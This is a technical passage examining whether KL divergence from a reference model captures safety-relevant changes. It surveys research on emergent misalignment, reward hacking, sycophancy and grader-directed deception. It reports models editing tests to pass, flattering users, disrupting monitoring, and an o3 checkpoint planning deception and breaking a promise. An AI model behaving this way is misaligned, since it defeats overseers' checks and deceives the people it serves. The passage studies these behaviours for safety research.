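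There is also some evidence about the safety-trained model. When the team fine-tuned it on math problems mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in the selected tokens and its safety score fell together. A weak ordinary KL penalty didn't preserve the refusals, and a strong one kept the model from learning the new task. The team's method applies the penalty only to the selected tokens, with more weight on those that best distinguish the two models. Across their tests, it reduced harmful compliance to between 6% and 9% on one benchmark and between 14% and 30% on another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

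This supports the view that distance from a trusted model is a sound measure if it gives more weight to what matters. But the weights came from refusals of harmful requests. Flattery and deception may not have a small vocabulary of their own, since a false statement can use the same words as a true one.

### Reporting by position and prompt type

Suppose safety prompts make up 5% of a test set. A model that diverges by 20 nats on those prompts and 0.1 nats on the rest averages about 1.1 nats, the same as a model that diverges by 1.1 nats on every prompt. Successful safety training might produce the first pattern. The second suggests that the training also affected ordinary tasks, which would be a reason to rerun the capability tests. Reporting the average for each type of prompt separately distinguishes the two.

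Measuring divergence at each token position gives more information about the kind of change. A peak in the first few tokens could come from a new greeting, format or tendency to refuse, and a developer can find out which by reading a few openings. A peak in the middle of a response is harder to find by reading, so the measurements are more useful there.

Some tokens have a high divergence only because they tend to appear early. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by taking each token's average divergence and subtracting the average at the positions where it occurs. If "cannot" averages 0.8 nats and the positions where it appears average 0.6, only 0.2 nats are specific to the word.

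Even a token-by-token breakdown of divergence doesn't show whether a change is good. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safe Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its divergence from the safe model was also greatest at the first few tokens. Safety training and its removal can therefore produce much the same pattern of divergence across token positions, and someone has to read the responses to tell them apart.

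## Narrow fine-tuning that produces broad misalignment

When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, it makes sense to measure the change on harmful requests. But fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas its training data didn't cover. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts to behave badly in many others. This would be strong evidence that divergence misses what matters if the change to the model is small, which depends on how we measure it.

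### The original finding

Betley, Tan and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o and several open models to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned GPT-4o, when asked about other subjects, told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated wiping out humanity.

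According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. Training a model to write insecure code for a class presumably changes its coding output about as much as training it to give insecure code to unsuspecting users. If only the second makes the model broadly misaligned, the amount of divergence on the training task can't determine whether broad misalignment occurs.

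### Little data, few parameters, low divergence

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, produced broad misalignment with a single pass through only 5,400 examples. But the number of examples is a poor guide to how far a model has moved or how firmly it has changed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that speed was an artifact of response lengths in the training data. When the lengths were equalized and the meaning preserved, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

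The number of trained parameters can also be tiny. Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest adapter (rank 1) has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work that induced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers of models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. But the product of the two thin matrices can change all 16.8 million weights, and LoRA doesn't limit the size of the change.

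Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment confined to the training domain. The size of the weight change can therefore be a misleading measure of harm, and a penalty on it would favor the broader misalignment.

The remaining sense of "small" is a low KL divergence, but none of these studies reports the KL divergence between an emergently misaligned model and its reference. The misalignment rates do set a minimum for it. Kaczér and colleagues put 24 open-ended questions to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses. The share that was coherent but misaligned rose from 0.08% before fine-tuning to 25.3% after training on bad legal advice. By the bound for a single behavior, that change requires a KL divergence of at least 1.24 nats per response, averaged over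 those questions. The minimum is 0.91 nats for bad medical advice and 0.12 nats for insecure code, which raised the rate to only 4.0%. The starting rate is a rough estimate, but it affects the bound mainly through its logarithm.

So emergent misalignment requires some minimum KL divergence on the questions where it appears. That divergence could still be well within the 6-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used, and 1.24 nats over a 250-token response is only about 0.005 nats per token. The bound doesn't apply to divergence on the legal training prompts, where a developer would most likely have measured it.

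### A modest shift between fixed answers

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Each test prompt had one aligned and one misaligned answer, fixed in advance. They compared the average log-probability per token that a model gave to each answer, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the difference toward the misaligned answer. They also let the models answer 168 other prompts freely, eight times each.

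| Training data | Shift on 50 answer pairs (nats per token) | Shift on 10 further pairs | Misaligned free responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.45 | 0.29 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 0.47 | 0.30 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 0.41 | 0.29 | 27.3% |

The shift of 0.29 looks small beside a misalignment rate of a quarter or a third because it is an average per token. It means that the misaligned answer gained a factor of about 1.34 per token relative to the aligned one, and these factors multiply. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the shift adds up to 29 nats, and the odds between the two complete answers change by a factor of about 4 trillion.

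It also compares only two particular answers and ignores every other response the model could give, so it is not a KL divergence. The medical model wrote both answers in each pair, so the answers may suit some models better than others. On the ten further pairs, the three shifts were almost identical, although the finance model misbehaved about a quarter more often than the other two.

Haseeb and Tahir also traced part of the misalignment to a few attention heads. In each model, they ranked the 368 heads in the first 23 layers by their contribution to an internal direction associated with misaligned answers, then replaced the outputs of the top five with the original model's. On nine prompts, this reduced the finance model's misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads in the same layers gave a rate of 55.3%. The medical model's rate fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%,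 compared with 33.5% when random heads were replaced. Much of the broad misalignment can therefore depend on a small part of the network, even though training adjusted weights throughout it.

### Uneven changes across behaviors and models

The misalignment rate is itself a summary, and it can hide as much as an average divergence does. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight behaviors on about 3,200 items, leaving out items from the same domain as the training data. To compare behaviors that start at different rates, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible. If deception rises from 50% to 75%, for example, the shift is 0.5. These are some of the averages over the 13 datasets:

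| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected in the overall figure, but it became much more deceptive. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so it had less room to grow than the normalized figures might suggest. Ministral also lost almost seven points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be error.

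Most later studies reuse the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced. These questions give a fair idea of how much a model changed overall, but a poor idea of which behaviors changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they differed most, while repeated measurements of the same model differed by about 0.07. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the remaining difference could come from the training seed.

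A KL divergence will leave out even more than this rate, which was built to detect misalignment, because the divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with misalignment. Qwen3.8-27B's outputs on the training tasks must have changed, since its adapters learned the training data and remained active during the tests, but its behavior elsewhere hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect the architecture is the reason, because the adapters left a large part of the network's token-mixing machinery unmodified.

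Models fine-tuned from the same source also vary widely. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 213 adapters that other people had trained on Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B for various purposes. Each model was scored on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories and compared with its source. Depending on the test set, between 44% and 65% of the results counted as largely unchanged. The rest included shifts in both directions, and in some cases one model became safer in a category while another from the same source became riskier in it.

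Yoshida and colleagues then trained a module that takes the changes fine-tuning made to a model's internal activations as input and predicts whether safety improved or declined. For new models and new categories, it got the direction right 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48% and 51%. The direction of the safety shift was hard to infer even with detailed access to what changed inside a model, and a KL divergence contains no information about direction.

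### A KL penalty during narrow fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues asked whether companies that let customers fine-tune their models could prevent emergent misalignment during training. They used four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful answers to legal, medical and security questions. One of their defenses added a KL penalty to the training loss. The penalty compared the model's prediction over the whole vocabulary with the original model's at each token of a training answer. It therefore applied only to text from the dataset, not to general questions or the model's own responses.

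Another defense mixed ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. The best version selected answers to which the aligned model assigned high probability and deliberately misaligned models, trained on other domains, assigned low probability. It also removed refusals, which had made the model's general answers less coherent. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with either a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or selected examples equal to 5% of the training data. "General" is the percentage of misaligned responses to the 24 open-ended questions, where lower is better. "Narrow" is the percentage on held-out questions from the training domain, where higher means the model learned more of what it was taught.

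| Training data | No defense: general, narrow | KL penalty: general, narrow | Selected data: general, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0, 51.6 | 0.4, 25.7 | 0.3, 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3, 22.7 | 2.2, 8.7 | 0.8, 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8, 51.7 | 1.6, 35.8 | 1.5, 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3, 16.8 | 2.0, 6.6 | 1.3, 18.2 |

Both defenses removed at least 90% of the general misalignment, but the KL penalty also cut narrow learning by 31% to 62%. Kaczér and colleagues treat preserving narrow learning as a goal, even when the task is harmful legal advice, because a defense that blocks unusual behavior in the training domain could also block customers with legitimate but unusual needs.

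With a 32-billion-parameter model, the two methods were more evenly matched. The KL penalty left less general misalignment than 5% selected data on three of the four datasets (e.g. 2.5% against 7.9% for medical), but it again greatly reduced narrow learning. Raising the selected data to 50% brought general misalignment below 0.5% on all four datasets and left narrow learning mostly intact.

Each of these scores comes from a single training run. The paper reports two scores for the KL penalty on legal data at the same strength, 2.2% in the main results and 3.0% in a comparison of strengths, which gives some idea of the noise. Differences of about a point between defenses mean little, but the drop from 25.3% is far too large to be this kind of noise.

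Another defense penalized changes in the model's internal activations, but general misalignment stayed about the same, at 26.8% for legal data. This is only weak evidence against internal activations as a better way to measure distance, because results hardly varied across a hundredfold range of penalty strengths. Even the strongest penalty may have been too weak to constrain the model.

### Harmless tasks under the same penalty

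Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty also blocks useful learning by having the model simplify arithmetic expressions whose symbols have new meanings. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy on the three versions with redefined symbols. With the penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as with no training. When the symbols kept their normal meanings, accuracy was 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

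The redefined task needs answers to which the original model gives almost no probability, so the penalty should make it much harder to learn, but a complete failure is more surprising. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million. With a coefficient of 0.1, the sum of the loss and the penalty is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of nearly 70%, assuming the training software averages both over tokens in the same way. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its coefficient suggests, or one pass through the data may have been too little training. The zeros come from one training recipe and don't establish that a KL penalty must prevent this kind of learning.

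In the more realistic test, the model answered questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in post-training data. The original model scored 0%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The penalty did no visible harm here, but this too was a single run, and the five-seed repeat in the paper's table leaves out the KL penalty.

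The evidence that the penalty reduces task performance is clearest for reinforcement learning on school mathematics, because those figures are averages over three seeds. Without a penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7%. With penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, the last slightly below its score before training.

### Safety loss during harmless mathematics training

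Safety can decline even when the training data is harmless. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (February 2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues gave safety training to a Mistral model and to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used many combinations of learning rate and training length, with and without LoRA. They report the divergence each run reached, which the studies of emergent misalignment do not.

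Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL per token from the safety-trained model grew. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness dropped sharply in every model. In a wider set of 48 fine-tuning settings for Mistral, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. These divergences are large, amounting to 4 to 60 nats over a 200-token response, and the upper end is far beyond the KL budgets common in reinforcement learning.

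This is the best direct evidence that safety declines more at higher divergence in supervised fine-tuning, but helpfulness fell too, much as general capabilities are forgotten. A high divergence may therefore just identify runs that trained too hard. The paper's main text doesn't name the prompts on which the team measured divergence. As with forgetting, a link between divergence and safety scores would be unsurprising if divergence was measured on safety prompts, and more useful if it was measured on mathematics prompts.

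The same study shows that equal divergence can do unequal damage. Larger models kept more of their safety at a given KL. So did models prepared with the team's own method, FRPO, which trains a policy to keep its reward high under any later change within a KL limit. In place of the average reward r, it maximizes

−λ × ln(average of exp(−r/λ))

which penalizes occasional very bad responses heavily when λ is small. Suppose one policy always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their averages are equal, but with λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. The second policy is fragile because later training can do a great deal of damage, for little divergence, by making its rare bad response more common.

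After mathematics training, Mistral models prepared with FRPO refused more harmful requests than those prepared with ordinary GRPO. Both learned about the same amount of mathematics, with the FRPO models scoring 56.2% and the GRPO models 55.5%. A KL threshold that preserves safety in one starting model can therefore be too loose for another, even if the two have the same architecture and learn the new task equally well.

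### Less harm or less learning

Kaczér's results could have two explanations. The broad harm may grow with divergence, so limiting divergence limits the harm. Or the penalty may slow all learning, so the model does less harm because it has learned less overall.

The redefined arithmetic and the mathematics runs favor the second reading, as does the loss of narrow learning on all four harmful datasets. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also favors it. The paper tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to produce broad misalignment along with the narrow learning.

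Weaker penalties tell against the idea that this is the whole explanation. Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths, with these misalignment rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Penalty coefficient | Medical: general | Medical: narrow | Legal: general | Legal: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
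| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With the penalty set to 0.03, general misalignment from the medical data fell by almost half, with no visible loss of narrow learning. The difference was larger for insecure code, where general misalignment fell by 87% and narrow misalignment by 3%. If the penalty only slowed learning, the two should have fallen by more similar amounts.

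The comparison slightly understates how much narrow learning is lost under the penalty. Incoherent responses never count as misaligned, and penalized models produced fewer of them, so more of their responses could count. Among coherent responses alone, a coefficient of 0.03 still reduced general misalignment more than narrow misalignment, by 41% to 89% across the four datasets compared with 9% to 30%. A fixed cutoff on the judge's score could exaggerate this difference if the general responses were only just bad enough to count as misaligned.

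A plausible explanation is that fitting the data requires the new behavior in the training domain but not the spillover, so a weak penalty removes the spillover and a strong one removes both. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that narrow fine-tuning shifts internal activations in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts, so limiting one shift would partly limit the other. This could explain why a penalty on legal answers also affects answers to unrelated questions.

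This supports using a KL penalty to reduce misalignment more than it supports using KL divergence to measure it. Kaczér and colleagues report penalty coefficients but not the resulting divergences, so we can't tell from their data whether two models at the same divergence are equally misaligned. Models fine-tuned on harmless versions of the same datasets would make a good test. Fine-tuning on sound legal advice left general misalignment at 0.3%. If that model had moved as far from the original as the one trained on the harmful version, the size of the divergence would be nearly useless for telling them apart. The penalty's effect also seems fragile. Kaczér and colleagues note that, in work by Soligo and colleagues, the broad misalignment returned after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

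### Choosing the prompts to protect

Mixing general examples into the training data reduced general misalignment without sacrificing the narrow task. In one version, Kaczér and colleagues had the original model answer ordinary prompts and added its answers to the training data. Training on these samples minimizes the reference-first KL divergence, up to a constant, so it acts as a KL penalty on ordinary prompts. With additions equal to 5% of the legal dataset, general misalignment fell from 25.3% to 2.5%, and narrow misalignment stayed at about 23%. The KL penalty on legal prompts reduced general misalignment by a similar amount but prevented more than half of the narrow learning. On this evidence, staying close to the reference matters most on prompts where the model should not change.

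Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Selective Generalization*, which compared seven ways of using a limited amount of alignment data to prevent emergent misalignment and similar side effects. A simple KL penalty on the alignment data outperformed more sophisticated methods, but they still found a consistent trade-off between new capabilities and alignment. Unlike Kaczér and colleagues, they concluded that just adding alignment data to the training mix was not enough.

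Both approaches work only if the chosen prompts cover the harm. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 acceptable answers about selecting animals by sex, mostly in farming and breeding. On questions about gender equality among people, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, it never exceeded 2%.

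For the model that rose from 3.4% to 51%, the divergence on the gender-equality questions is at least about 1.05 nats per response. If one in a hundred prompts were of this kind, that minimum would add only 0.01 nats to the average over prompts. General safety data did not reliably fix the problem either. In a parallel experiment on privacy, Bakman and colleagues added up to four times as many safety examples as training examples, and misalignment remained high. Aligned examples from the affected domain removed it, but a developer would have to know which domain that was, and nothing in the training data had looked unsafe.

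## Reward hacking, sycophancy and deception during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data teaches a model to imitate bad examples, but reinforcement learning can produce bad behavior without them. The policy tries out responses, and the high-scoring ones become more common, including cheating, flattery and lies if the grader rewards them. If divergence measured these behaviors well, their rates would rise with the KL divergence from the reference model, at least within a run and ideally across runs. Direct plots of that relation are hard to find. The closest experiments either count a behavior at successive stages of training or vary the KL penalty but report an outcome other than the behavior's rate.

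Training stage is a poor proxy for divergence. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned from automatically checked answers with no KL penalty. Over about a million attempts, the reward climbed, while the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. A behavior that grew steadily throughout such a run would have no consistent relation to divergence later on.

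### Counting hacks

Take again the automatic grader that rewards hacks and honest solutions equally, with a reference model that passes 8% of the time by solving the problem and 2% by hacking the test. If a pass earns 1 point, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives:

| Penalty coefficient β | Honest passes | Hacks | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 8% | 2% | 0 |
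| 1 | 19% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 15% | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 2.30 |

The hacking rate rises smoothly with divergence, and so does the rate of honest passes. If the reference model's rates of hacks and honest passes were swapped, the same 1.21 nats of divergence would bring 61% hacks. Hacking can therefore track divergence closely within every run even though divergence is a poor guide to which of two runs hacks more.

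In real training, learning on one prompt also affects others, and *Wrong the Same Way* varied the KL penalty to see how it changes this effect. In one setting without a strong penalty, the share of hacks among accepted answers was about 10 percentage points below the formula's prediction. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back up to the prediction, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over 10 seeds. In another setting, training with GRPO pushed the share 66 points above the prediction. A penalty that pulls the policy back toward the reference model's mix of accepted answers should reduce hacking there. The same penalty can therefore increase or decrease hacking, depending on whether the reference model's mix is better or worse than the one training would otherwise reach.

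*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives a more favorable result for the penalty. Raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO training lowered the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate. A policy can also win more comparisons by writing more clearly, however, so the higher win rate does not by itself show that hacking decreased. Lowering the reward ceiling had a similar effect, which suggests that much of the benefit came from limiting how strongly the policy pursued reward and did not depend on measuring distance from a reference model.

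Coding experiments count hacks but rarely isolate the effect of the KL penalty. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on difficult programming-contest problems. A manual check of 400 submissions labeled as hacks confirmed all of them, so the counts are trustworthy. Some runs had no KL penalty and others had a coefficient of 0.01, but the runs with the penalty also started from different checkpoints, trained first on synthetic documents, and sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 16. Any difference in hacking between the two groups could come from the penalty or from any of these other changes.

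*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) plots reward hacking and broader misalignment over training steps. In both of its settings, misaligned behavior on other tests began to rise when the policy started to hack. In one setting, the models were first trained on synthetic documents and seemed to accept that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. They still became more misaligned than models that hacked after being prepared only with prompts, and more misaligned than models trained on the same documents and then in an environment designed to resist hacking.

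The document-trained models were also somewhat more willing to disrupt a monitoring system before reinforcement learning began. Divergence measured from the start of reinforcement learning is zero at that point by definition, so it would never include this part of the misalignment. Divergence from an earlier reference model would include it, but also all the harmless effects of the document training.

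### Sentences and plans

One informal argument is that the penalty will do little to prevent cheating because it works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the model's text natural but puts little pressure on long-term plans, so a policy could write a fluent, well-organized response whose conclusion is that it should cheat.

Suppose the reference model edits the tests in 1% of its attempts at a hard programming problem. A policy that always edits them, but otherwise writes as the reference would, diverges by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, however long the response is. Over 5,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.001 nats per token. A policy that writes gibberish might diverge by 5 nats at every token, or 500 nats in the first 100 tokens.

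Lambert reports that the open-source training code open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. At that value, the decision to cheat lowers the reward by 0.23 points if the penalty is summed over the whole response, while the gibberish lowers it by 25. If a pass is worth 1 point and editing the tests always works, cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever the honest success rate is below about 77%. The penalty for deciding to cheat is even smaller in training code that averages over tokens.

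Despite this argument, the penalty does depend partly on the plan. It is larger for a plan that the reference model would almost never begin, and for one that requires many separate unlikely choices. Ten independent choices with a probability of 1% each would add 46 nats. But the early steps of a plan often make the later ones likely. Once the model has written that it will change the test file, the reference model would probably continue by changing it, much as Mixtral kept the silent teacher silent in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

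The penalty can also be large because of a model's wording, even when nothing is wrong with its plan. Models trained on automatically checked answers sometimes start to use apparently nonsensical language in their reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that this kind of training permits unlimited drift in language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose on new reasoning tasks, where the base model could not already produce the desired behavior. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward.

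Strange language in a model's reasoning should show up clearly in a token-by-token comparison with the reference model. Divergence could therefore detect something relevant to safety, because people who monitor a model's reasoning need to understand it. But a policy may solve a problem honestly in strange language or describe a dishonest plan in ordinary English.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

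Developers of reasoning models often removed the KL penalty because it slowed learning. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy. His team tested the penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the penalty coefficient β to zero.

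Another reason is that many of these models learn from answers that a program can check. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models, which were the original reason for the penalty. This argument is more convincing for mathematics than for software, because a policy can't easily change whether a number is correct but may be able to edit the tests used to grade its code. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert says that models in large-scale reinforcement learning now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task.

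Long agent tasks also made training unstable for another reason, which is that the copy of the policy that generates responses, called the sampler, can differ from the copy that the algorithm updates. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and if training continues in the meantime, part of its response comes from an outdated version of the policy. The software that generates text and the software that trains on it can also compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. In TMax, instabilities were absent below 5 turns and increased beyond 10. Developers therefore shifted their attention from the policy's distance from the reference model to its distance from the sampler.

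PPO already limits that distance by looking at how much the probability of each sampled token has changed, as a ratio, and usually clips changes beyond about 20%. DPPO, one of the newer methods Lambert describes, instead uses the total variation distance between the two copies, treating each prediction as a choice between the sampled token and everything else. It ignores tokens where the distance is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use related rules that discard unreliable tokens. Ratio and distance can disagree sharply:

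| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 10 | 0.00009 |
| 50% to 58% | 1.16 | 0.08 |

PPO's limit would stop the first change and allow the second. A limit on total variation distance could do the opposite. The total variation limit makes sense for stability, since the ratio for a rare token is mostly noise. But it would also let a rare behavior become many times more common without using up much of the limit, a safety weakness that Cohen and colleagues pointed out in another setting.

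Limiting a policy's divergence from the sampler at each update does not limit how far it can eventually diverge from the starting model. Suppose each update raises the odds of a one-in-a-million behavior by 2%. Each new version then diverges from the previous one by at most about 0.00005 nats. After 700 updates, the policy shows the behavior in 51% of its responses, and its divergence from the starting model is at least 6.4 nats.

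Developers can measure divergence from the reference model even when training doesn't penalize it. The OLMo run had β = 0, and its developers still recorded the divergence. But a recipe with no reference policy doesn't produce this measurement as a by-product, so someone has to keep a frozen copy of the reference model and score samples with it. This adds a small amount of compute compared with training.

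### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy from reinforcement learning is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model endorsed almost anything users said. In one widely reported exchange, a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and the model treated this as a powerful insight.

According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this overpowered the main rewards during training. The model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. The account doesn't include a divergence figure for the update.

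Every update changes a model, so a divergence figure would have raised an alarm only if this update had moved the model further than earlier updates that caused no trouble. Nothing looked wrong on the measures OpenAI was watching during training. Asking the model to assess some bad ideas would have tested for the problem directly, whatever the divergence was.

An older experiment plotted scores against KL divergence, but the scores measured overall preference. Lambert describes how Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It optimized a policy against one model, scored it with both, and plotted the scores against the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. A gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting quirks of the model it trained on. The gap can't show sycophancy that people reward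 consistently. If the people who made the comparisons preferred responses that agreed with them, both halves of the data would contain that preference, and both scores would rise as the policy became more flattering.

Lambert, drawing on work by Sharma and colleagues, attributes sycophancy to data that favors supportive and confident answers over accurate and well-calibrated ones. So the risk of sycophancy is no lower in the early part of a reward curve, where more divergence still seems to bring improvement, than in the later part.

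### Deception and beliefs about the grader

Deception is a harder problem because a model can behave honestly during training for a reason that would make it lie elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for one such reason, reward-seeking. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

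Suppose the grader rewards honesty throughout training. One policy may be honest because its developers want honesty, and another because the grader rewards it, yet both can give the same responses with the same probabilities. On prompts where they do, they are the same distance from the reference model under KL, chi-squared or any other measure based on output probabilities. They differ only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

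Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. They generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and fine-tune two copies of the model on different sets. The first set states that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The second set reverses these preferences. If the first copy writes more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

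The opposing authority is necessary because when the team described only one authority's preference in early trials, models inferred that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and used them.

The team measures the result as a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[b/(1 − b)]

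where a is the rate of a feature when the grader prefers it and b is its rate when the grader prefers the alternative. Log-odds avoid a problem with plain differences, which can't grow much for a feature that is already very common or very rare.

They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader over users. The team attributes this error to that model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader.

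### Checkpoints from one o3 run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the checkpoints had simply become more responsive to documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on ordinary agent tasks and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

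Because a preference for list comprehensions is harmless, the team repeated the test with documents about honesty. In one version, the grader wanted the task completed at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column applies the single-behavior bound to the two copies of each checkpoint, treating the copy in the first column as the policy.

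| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds | Minimum KL between the copies (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 | 1.7 |

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model described its plan in its reasoning as explicit deception, then made the promise and broke it. In a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

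As with the aligned and unaligned versions in *ShallowDefend*, comparing the two copies with each other is more informative than comparing either with the reference model. Both copies started from the same model and had the same kind of training, and they differ mainly in how their documents described the grader and the leadership. On a task that sets the grader against the leadership, a large divergence between the copies is therefore fairly easy to interpret.

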